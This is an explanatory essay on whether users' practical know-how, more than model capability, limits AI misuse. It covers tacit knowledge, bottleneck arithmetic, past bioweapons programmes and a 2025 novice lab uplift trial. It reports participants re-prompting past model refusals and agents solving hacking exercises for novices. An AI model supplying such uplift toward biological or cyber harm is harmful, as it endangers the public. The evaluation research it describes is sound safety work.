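# Is operational know-how, rather than model capability, what limits the misuse of AI?

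## What does it mean to say that know-how, not capability, limits misuse?

Misuse of AI means deliberately using an AI system to harm others. Someone might use it to break into a company's computers, defraud strangers, make sexual images of a classmate or, in the case that worries governments most, produce a biological weapon. AI developers guard against this largely by testing what their models can do in biology or hacking. Several have published capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards.

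A common objection to such tests is that they measure the model, when misuse is limited by the user's lack of skill. A model may contain a lot of information about virology and still be of little use to someone who has no laboratory experience and cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. If the objection is right, an alarming test score overstates the danger for as long as users stay unskilled. But users' lack of skill can't be relied on to prevent misuse if the objection is wrong, or was right only for the models of 2025. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, write that risk depends on the user's expertise and intent, on access to laboratory tools and materials and on safeguards, as well as on what the AI can do. Few people would dispute that list, but they disagree about which of these factors limits misuse in practice.

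### The terms

Model capability is what an AI system can do when a competent person gets the best out of it. A clumsy question can get a reply well short of that best. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's best performance. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little or no laboratory experience used leading language models to work on computer-based biology problems, some for as long as 13 hours. The models working alone often scored higher than the people using them, which means the users did not draw out the models' full capability.

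Operational know-how is the practical skill needed to set up, tune, run and repair an operation, including the skill of getting good work out of an AI system. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) separates technical sophistication, which is what a person can do with AI (prompt it, host it, build workflows around it, modify it), from prior domain knowledge, which is what the person already knows about biology or hacking without AI. A person can have one without the other. A virologist, for example, may have almost no experience prompting AI. Studies of misuse often recruit "novices", people with little or no training in the task, but each study sets its own cut-off, and a novice in biology may be quite practised with chatbots.

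Some know-how is tacit, meaning that it is hard to put into words and is usually learned by practice or from a teacher. Zhang uses the sociologist Harry Collins's three categories of tacit knowledge: weak, which people could write down but have not; somatic, which consists of physical and perceptual skills; and communal, which a person absorbs by belonging to a group that does the work. A model trained on text could plausibly supply the weak kind, but it is less obvious how it would supply a steady hand. Writers on biosecurity often use the term more loosely. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), note that it can cover any know-how that a laboratory experiment requires, and in that sense "tacit knowledge is the barrier" means little more than that experiments are hard.

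Models can also have know-how. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of how well models reason about laboratory procedures and adapt them, found that models were comparatively good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence. They did worse on questions that required tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would think best. A model that improves on such questions becomes more capable and also supplies know-how, so the question of which one limits misuse will not always have a clear answer.

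Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than similar people do without it. Researchers usually measure it with a randomised trial. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) concede that "human uplift study" is a misnomer, since some of these trials find no improvement. Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK government's AI institute uses the word only for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

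An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps. While a chatbot tells the user which command to type, an agent types the command itself, reads the error message and tries something else. Agents matter to the argument because they do some of the user's work, so the user needs less skill.

### Set-up, tuning and reliability

Several difficulties can stop an unskilled user. One is set-up friction, the trouble of getting a system running at all. In 2026 this was often small but not absent. When Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial coding agent on hacking exercises in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the main thing a user still had to be able to do was install it. They add that some non-technical people may find even that daunting, and that chatbots can help them.

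Tuning friction is the work of adapting a general system to a particular task, such as connecting a model to other software, retraining it on new data, or translating general laboratory instructions into settings for the machine on the bench. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes early trials at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which this translation failed. Volunteers kept getting instructions from a version of ChatGPT that took video and audio to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

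Reliability friction is the burden of noticing failures and repairing them. A plausible wrong quantity is harder to notice than a missing red button. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a large trial in which LLM assistance produced no significant rise in the number of novices finishing a set of laboratory tasks, and it cautions that beginners may lack the knowledge to recognise an incorrect answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised by the trade outlet TechInformed, described related problems in AI agents, which issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and could not recover from simple errors without a person. That description was soon out of date, as by April 2026 the human help that Sperisen and colleagues had to give amounted to working around processes that had hung.

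These frictions also fade at different rates. One person who writes a good installer solves the set-up problem for everyone who uses it later, but someone or something has to catch errors on every run.

### When every step has to work

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give the argument about bottlenecks a mathematical form. They break a cyberattack into steps and assume that the attacker must succeed at all of them. The chance of overall success is then a product:

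P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing that step given that the earlier ones worked. Economists will recognise a relative of Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model of production, which takes its name from the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger; *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends it to workers who each perform two tasks.

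Take an abstract operation with four steps, A to D, and some invented numbers.

| Situation | A | B | C | D | Whole operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | about 5% |
| Perfect help with B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 6.3% |
| Modest help with C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | about 15% |
| Ten independent tries at C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.7 | about 33% |

Raising a step's chance of success from p to q multiplies the whole operation's chance by q/p. Improving step B, already at 0.8, can raise the operation's chance by a factor of 1.25 at most, while improving step C could raise it tenfold. C is the bottleneck, the step whose improvement would most raise the chance that the whole operation succeeds. A model that answers every question about B perfectly will do very well on a test of B but raise the operation's chance of success by little more than one percentage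 point. This is why *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of automation in ordinary jobs, warns that the share of steps open to AI can mislead when the steps depend on one another. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), a trial that found mostly insignificant uplift, likewise recommends concentrating measurement on "key bottleneck tasks".

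The last row of the table shows how much retries matter. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of success on each try has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of failing ten times in a row, and so about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Once retries raise C to 0.65, it limits the operation only slightly more than D, which is at 0.7. Murray and colleagues use the same logic where an attacker can attempt several alternatives. They calculate the chance that A or B works as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), which gives 19% for two tries at 0.1, and they use a separate rule where the attacker can attempt only one. The number of tries depends on the attacker as much as on the model. Zhang asks whether a test should count one success in five attempts or one in a hundred, and says the answer depends on the time and money an attacker can spend.

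This arithmetic assumes that the tries are independent, and often they are not. Suppose step C has a 10% success rate because one person in ten has the skill and always succeeds, while the other nine never do. The first-try figures would be the same, but after ten tries each, only 10% of the group would have succeeded, not 65%. Repetition doesn't make up for missing skill unless people learn as they go. (Romero-Severson and colleagues allowed their volunteers a second attempt, but an expert gave brief guidance first, so the result reflects coaching as well as persistence.) Retries also help only if someone can tell which one worked. On a computer this may be clear immediately, but a novice with ten conflicting sets of instructions may have no idea which to believe.

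Success at different steps of an operation can be correlated too. Suppose half the people in a group each have a 90% chance of completing each of two steps, and the other half have a 10% chance. Multiplying the average chance for each step, 50%, gives a 25% chance of completing both. The true chance is 41%, because the same capable people tend to complete both steps. Murray and colleagues partly account for this by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one has. They call their all-or-nothing treatment of steps a "first-order approximation". For example, it leaves out partial success and only crudely accounts for the fact that a method that has worked once will probably work again.

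Failures can also set an operation back or be noticed. If each failed try at C has a 10% chance of being discovered and ending the operation, an attacker who makes up to ten tries succeeds about 46% of the time instead of 65%. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the attacker succeeds about 18% of the time. A hobbyist probing a practice network may therefore be much more likely to succeed than a criminal inside a closely monitored bank, even if they have the same skill and the same model.

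### A strong claim and a weak one

People who say that know-how limits misuse may mean one of two things. The strong form holds that better models add little while users lack skill, because the steps least likely to succeed are ones a model cannot help with. The weak form holds that a lack of skill limits today's users, but that models may come to supply that skill.

The strong and weak forms of the claim both predict that an unskilled person with a good chatbot will usually fail, so a trial with that result cannot decide between them. A better test is to change the model while keeping users' skill the same. If the strong form is true, novices with newer models should do about as badly as novices with older ones. On hacking exercises, the evidence already favours the weak form. Participants in RAND's trial, using the chatbots of 2025, almost never finished the harder challenges. Sperisen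 and colleagues then gave the same challenges to AI agents, with prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the agents solved every one in under an hour. However, the practice systems had no active defenders, and the challenges required no physical work.

The strong form of the claim has the most support in biology. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person, and they reserve the term "real uplift" for gains that appear in laboratory work and not just in a written plan. Jia and colleagues dispute the claim. They think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience would be a poor safeguard even if AI taught people nothing very advanced.

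A direct test of the weak form would be to give beginners written know-how and observe what they do with it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes such a design in a harmless setting. Researchers randomly assigned novice tutors to different written versions of experts' tacit knowledge, had them reply to students' mistakes, and judged how useful and caring the replies were.

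### What else could explain the failures

A low success rate or a low number of attacks does not by itself indicate that attackers lack skill, because at least five other causes would produce much the same numbers.

The model's advice may be wrong. Researchers can check by reading the transcripts and asking whether a careful person who did exactly as told would have succeeded, or by giving the same kind of novice a more accurate model. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), read the transcripts of the 2025 laboratory trial and found frequent incorrect advice. Reading transcripts is slow, and METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, lists spotting the bad advice in hundreds of pages of conversation among the field's open problems. It also can't fully separate bad advice from missing skill, because an expert might have caught the error,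 in which case both caused the failure.

Tasks on a computer allow a neater method. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Suppose the success rates are 10%, 60% and 30%. Dividing 30 by 10 gives an uplift ratio of 3, so the model helps. But people with the model do only half as well as the model alone, which suggests they aren't drawing out what it can do. If the model alone also scored 30%, its capability would be the more likely limit.

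Refusals may also limit misuse, since developers train models to decline dangerous requests. Researchers can test this by running the same harmless stand-in task with safeguards on and off, and counting refusals in the logs. How much refusals matter seems to vary by setting. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting what they needed.

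Access to materials could also limit misuse. Laboratory trials provide little evidence about this because the organisers supply the materials; the Los Alamos volunteers received the reagents and equipment for the whole task. If people still fail under those conditions, a lack of materials did not stop them. If skilled people failed until someone supplied the materials, the barrier would be procurement.

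Fear of arrest and lack of intent are harder to detect because they affect how many people try and how often, and need not lower the success rate of those who do. Murray and colleagues count the number of people and attempts separately from the chance of success. If fear limits misuse, attempts should fall as the risk of being caught rises and be concentrated in places the police cannot reach. If lack of intent limits misuse, even people with the training, the materials and little to fear should make few attempts. Uplift studies cannot measure either limit, because volunteers in a supervised trial don't risk prison or intend harm.

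More than one of these barriers can operate at once, which makes a disappointing trial result easy to misread. Suppose two steps of an operation each have a 10% chance of success and the rest are certain to succeed, so the whole operation has a 1% chance. If a new model raises one of those two steps to 50%, the overall chance rises to 5%. In a trial with 75 people in each group, we would expect about one success without the model and four with it. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, even though the model has made success five times as likely.

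## Why did students of weapons programmes come to see skill as the barrier?

The argument that know-how limits misuse began in the philosophy of science, decades before AI chatbots. Researchers who studied nuclear and biological weapons took it up because it helped explain why programmes with money, trained scientists and detailed instructions so often failed, or took years to repeat work others had already done.

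### Knowledge that instructions leave out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people who can ride a bicycle, for instance, can't explain how they keep their balance. Polanyi thought that science depends on this kind of knowledge, which researchers pick up from the people they work with.

In a study published in 1974, Harry Collins followed groups of scientists who were trying to copy a new type of laser and found that none of them succeeded from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser. This shows that nobody had written down enough of the details, but it doesn't prove that the missing ones were impossible to write down.

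MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to the bomb, using historical records and weapons designers' recollections. Describing this work in The Independent, they write that physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, at first expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Edward Teller recalled that his fellow physicist Eugene Wigner thought bomb design would be so easy that Teller should not join the new laboratory at Los Alamos. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, and much of their work was on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

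If a weapon depends on the knowledge and skill of the people who make it, a country can also lose the ability to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if design work stopped, and no new generation learned from the old designers, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A state that wanted them again would have to do something more like inventing them than copying them. The United States experienced a small loss of this kind in the early 2000s. Specialists had retired after the Cold War, and the government ran into problems and rising costs when it tried to reproduce a foam used in Trident missile warheads, though it did eventually succeed. The historian Alex Spelling cites the episode in a set of book reviews by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. Writers on disarmament have since seen such losses as an opportunity.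 Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make it harder for a state to rearm.

### Five biological weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, made the most detailed case that skill is the barrier in biology. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) draws on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists and compares five programmes: the large American and Soviet ones, and the smaller, covert ones run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She concludes that the work was difficult, slow and expensive, and rarely achieved what the investment would suggest. In her view, these results depended much more on whether an organisation could create, retain and pass on knowledge than on its access to materials and equipment.

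Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence is the Soviet programme's attempt to move a weapon from one site to another. In a later article on AI, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she recounts that an institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent it to a facility in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, for production. The staff there were not novices, and they received extensive protocols and samples, yet production took five years to achieve. They could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the Russian institute came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to the local equipment, staff and conditions took a further three years of experiments. This history is strong evidence that large-scale production requires more than a complete set of instructions. It is less informative about smaller-scale work, where there is less to adapt.

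Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains the five outcomes with two groups of factors. The internal factors are how a programme divides up its work, how its managers behave and whether its scientists can learn from one another. The external ones include foreign help, money, location and the priority that leaders give the programme. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and political interference kept teams apart and encouraged some to fake results. By the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting 20 years earlier. The American programme suffered from repeated reorganisations and low priority, and it had nobody like General Leslie Groves, who had maintained political and financial support for the Manhattan Project. Iraq replaced competent scientists with party loyalists. South Africa's programme was free of political control, but its director used that freedom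 for personal gain.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, welcomed the book but raised two problems. One was that it did not say clearly what would count as success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a footnote defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and that by this standard the Americans and Soviets succeeded while the other three failed. This demanding standard excludes the 1984 salmonella attack in Oregon by followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, because it was crude and meant for a small area. It also excludes the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979, which Hymans thinks could have killed tens of thousands of people in different weather.

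Hymans also asked how the Soviet programme accomplished anything if its organisation was as bad as the book describes. He suggested that its size and fragmentation may have helped by letting scientists hide from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous and that some directors made progress despite the system. Both explanations are plausible, and five cases are too few to choose between them, especially with about eight interacting factors in the framework. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, asked for a table comparing the programmes on each factor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought this would risk oversimplifying, and she is probably right, but without something similar it is hard to tell which factor mattered most.

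### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the case people cite most often when discussing terrorists rather than states. The group killed people with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also spent years trying to make biological weapons, apparently without harming anyone with them. A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult to find out why, and published the results in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011).

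The cult had substantial resources. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, reports that by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, controlled some two dozen properties there and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, also writes that roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the group's crimes themselves, while ordinary members staffed the production facilities, often probably without knowing what they were for. The head of the biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then virology, but the programme worked with bacteria. Danzig said at the study's launch that such work takes "a hands-on feel", according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), an account of the event on the website of CNAS, the think tank that published the study.

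Keeping the work among trusted leaders hurt the programme, because they often exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. The group's fear of the police also interrupted the work, although Danzig's team thought that the police had been "remarkably lax". In 1990, for example, officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know about the weapons, but the cult thought a raid was imminent and dismantled its facilities. Philip Egert, in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, adds that the group lost some of its practical knowledge by moving operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

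All this fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, but it does not isolate lack of skill as the cause of the cult's failure. Bleek calls the failure "over determined", because the cult had several problems and any one of them would probably have stopped it. We therefore cannot tell from the failure how close any one step was to working, or how much the cult would have gained from better advice. Bleek also thinks that bungling contributed as much as the inherent difficulty of the task, and that a later group may be less inept.

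The same leaders ran the cult's chemical programme under the same secrecy, and that programme did kill people, so hierarchy and paranoia can't fully explain why the biological one failed. Danzig argues that biology demands more practical feel, and the mismatch between the lead scientist's training and the task supports this. Differences in materials and equipment may also have played a part.

There are few other cases to check this against. When Rosenau (2001) asked in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* why the cult had failed, Aum was the only group known to have tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. A decade later Bleek could add only one comparable effort outside a state programme, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI attributed the letters to an experienced microbiologist at an army laboratory. We would expect an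 attacker with that expertise if skill were the barrier, though this is only one case.

### Weak, somatic and communal knowledge

"Skill" means several things in these histories, and later writers separated them. Revill and Jefferson adapted Collins's categories to the study of biological weapons. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) used those categories in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* to question the idea that new technology was making biology easy for anyone.

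Weak tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but usually have not, such as the changes scientists make to a standard procedure to suit their own laboratory.

Jefferson and colleagues illustrate somatic knowledge, or physical skill, with an amateur biology group in Manchester that had built its own laboratory machine. The members found that the hardest part of their project was handling tiny volumes of liquid with a micropipette, and the more experienced among them said the proper technique had taken weeks to learn.

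Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a group whose members have different expertise, so no one member has all of it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that it tends to disappear when the group breaks up. She adds that organisations have habits and ways of reasoning that affect whether experiments work.

The weak kind of tacit knowledge is the easiest for an AI system to supply, since a model trained on many scientists' notes and conversations may have picked up tips that no single manual contains. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND went further in 2025. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they argued that tacit knowledge can be broken down into separate capabilities that a model might put into words, and that people should stop presuming it is a barrier to biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that such arguments define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a collection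 of tips. She says that even flawless written guidance is only text, and that a beginner cannot judge whether it is right.

Part of this dispute is about words. If knowledge stops being tacit as soon as someone writes it down, no chatbot can supply tacit knowledge, but chatbots can still reduce how much of it a person needs. Revill and Jefferson, who take the barrier seriously, accept that information technology has already partly eroded it. The claim that AI can't replace the remaining tacit knowledge is strongest for communal knowledge, and so for projects that need a team of specialists.

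The idea took a while to reach policymakers. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, found that none of six influential reports on biosecurity and synthetic biology used the term "tacit knowledge". A year later the United States submitted a paper on tacit knowledge to a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. By October 2026 the idea was common enough for Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to warn against relying on it.

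### SecureBio's reply

Jia and colleagues object that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that a student learns in a few days and judgement that takes a career to develop. Collins's categories explain why knowledge is hard to put into words, but a person assessing risk needs to know how long it takes to acquire and whether an attacker needs it at all. Some bodily skills come quickly with practice, while some expert judgement takes years and may be unnecessary for causing harm. They therefore arrange laboratory skills by how hard they are to learn:

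| Skill | Time to learn, as estimated by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to new equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no documentation covers | Years |

They agree that the skills at the bottom of the table are a real barrier to novices. But they think the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational skills, for which training materials are easy to find. Many procedures also tolerate some error. As evidence that ordinary people can learn the foundational skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer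 biological systems.

The distinction is a good one, and the two sides disagree less about learning times than they seem to. Jefferson and colleagues cite the Manchester amateurs to show that tacit knowledge is an obstacle, but those amateurs needed only weeks to learn to pipette, which matches SecureBio's table. That much practice is a nuisance, but it would hardly stop someone determined to do harm.

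The numbers are weaker evidence. A degree takes years of supervised study, so the number of graduates does not show how quickly someone could learn alone. iGEM does not show what unaided beginners can do either. Jefferson and colleagues report that its teams typically get considerable guidance from senior academics, and that students already trained in biology tend to do most of the daily laboratory work. One student who had hoped to gain laboratory experience gave up after a few weeks because the project left too little time to learn the basics and apply them.

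More importantly, a large number of people with basic training does not show that basic training is enough. If it were, hundreds of thousands of people would have had the necessary skill for years, and attacks would have to be rare for some other reason, such as a lack of intent or fear of being caught. Egert suggests that terrorist groups weigh their options and may see no point in a slow, uncertain project when conventional weapons are available. But attacks would also be rare if basic training were not enough, so their rarity does not settle the matter. To settle it, someone would have to establish how much skill each step of an operation demands. Nobody can responsibly publish that analysis in full, so outsiders have to take some of SecureBio's claim on trust.

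The historical evidence has a different weakness, which is that it comes mostly from trained scientists who were trying to build weapons on a large scale, and the obstacles they met mainly involved expert and communal know-how. Their failures are a reason to doubt that an individual with a chatbot could reproduce a state programme, but much weaker evidence that a lack of basic laboratory experience would stop someone attempting something simpler. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's fair answer is that producing an agent is only the first part of making a weapon, and each later stage needs other skills. SecureBio is discussing people completing laboratory procedures to produce pathogens, so she and SecureBio could both be right. A novice might manage the early work and still be a long way from a weapon that meets her definition. How reassuring that is depends on how much harm someone could do without such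 a weapon.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not treat the barrier as permanent either. Montgomery asked why governments shouldn't simply let their enemies waste effort on these weapons if they are so hard to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues that the United States and the Soviet Union had succeeded, and that leaving a group alone would give it the stability it needs to learn. "What is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another," she wrote. Her view is much closer to the weak form of the know-how claim than to the strong one. It leaves open whether AI could change the context enough to matter, and trials with beginners can answer that only for the more basic skills.

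## Do novices with an AI assistant succeed in a real laboratory?

In early 2025 AI systems began to beat biologists on written tests of laboratory knowledge. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. If novices lacked only information, such a model should have made many of them passable laboratory workers. Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested this in the summer of 2025 by putting 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks, about half of them with AI. It published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

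### How the trial worked

The participants came from the Boston area and were mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but half were in biological fields, so many were novices in laboratory work but not in biology. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. They could use the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions.

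People in the internet group could search the web, read papers and textbooks, and watch videos, but the organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of. The AI group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including those released during the trial. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content, so the trial did not test safeguards. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group.

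Participants attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The next three, the "core" tasks, were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring a quantity of RNA. For each task, the organisers gave participants a goal but no instructions. Participants had to find a procedure, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as many times as they liked, but nobody would help them.

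Two couriers collected the finished samples and mixed those from both groups together before anyone assessed them, so the assessors didn't know who had used AI, although the participants did. Before the work began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main measure of success. They lowered the standard for virus production after the trial had ended, because they had given participants too little material to meet the original one. But they did this before learning who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour either.

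### What happened

Few people completed the core tasks, and AI made no clear difference. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
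| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.290 |

The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, so a number above 1 favours AI. The ratio of 0.79 for the core tasks means people with AI were about a fifth less likely to finish, but a single extra success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The nonprofit Active Site warns in its plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing this result.

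The P value is the probability of getting a result at least this favourable to AI by chance if AI made no difference. Here it is about 76%. Researchers usually call a result significant when the P value is below 5%, and none of the results in the table meets that standard.

The difference between the groups in growing cells was close to statistically significant (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, which was a significant difference (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. I think this benefit is probable but not proven.

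The researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. They also tested only whether AI helped, which makes it easier to reach significance than testing whether it helped or hindered.

The AI group was ahead on four of the five tasks but behind on the core tasks as a whole because different people succeeded at different tasks. In the internet group, five of the nine people who produced the virus also assembled the DNA, compared with only four of the 14 in the AI group. The organisers supplied DNA for the virus task, so people could do it without having assembled any. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, we would expect only about two people in each group to manage both. In both groups, then, a few capable people account for most of the full completions.

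### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

The researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given the trial a statistical power of 90%, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large if it was real. But both groups did far worse than assumed, and nine successes among 153 people are too few to show much about how the groups differ.

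The researchers calculated that the trial had about 36% power, meaning a 36% chance of detecting an effect, if the true odds ratio was 2. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the internet group's odds were 5 to 71, and doubling them would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI really had that effect, a trial like this would miss it almost two times in three. For an odds ratio of 3, or a success rate of about 17%, the power was 73%. By the standard formula, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and this trial already cost $1.9 million, according to METR.

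The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The range is narrower in absolute terms, from a success rate 9.9 percentage points lower with AI to one 6.9 points higher. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 AI did not turn a large share of novices into competent laboratory workers, but poor evidence on whether it doubled a low success rate.

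The ratio matters a great deal for assessing risk, because doubling the chance of success doubles the expected number of successful attacks, even if that chance is small.

### Further through the steps

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and accounts for differences in participants' ability. It gives a risk ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

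For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, compared with a raw ratio of 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model uses results from all the tasks instead of relying on nine successes. This is probably the best single estimate of how much AI helped, but the researchers chose the method after the trial, and it assumes that the tasks have something in common. If AI helps with some kinds of laboratory work and hinders others, an average for a "typical" task may not describe any of them well.

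The researchers also split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead on all but the last step of assembling DNA. However, the steps within a task are not independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step has usually completed the first four, so an early lead carries over into later steps. Some of the early steps were also easy, such as reporting that one had started the task. When the researchers instead compared how far each person got, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. AI seems to have helped people more with starting the tasks than with finishing them.

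The differences between tasks fit poorly with a simple version of the know-how claim, in which models supply information and novices fail because they lack manual skill. Growing cells requires sterile technique and judging whether the cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without one, and the AI group probably did better. Assembling DNA, where AI helped least, involves a good deal of computer analysis. The researchers had expected 58.5% of the internet group to succeed at it, but 18% did. The models often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials for this task, and Rodriguez and colleagues later concluded that these mistakes could partly explain the low success rate.

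### How participants used the AI

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy or what a piece of equipment does.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to hold a tool or what a healthy sample looks like, which is hard to convey in text. The ranking may slightly understate how helpful AI was, because participants could have split their votes among models from three companies. But between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

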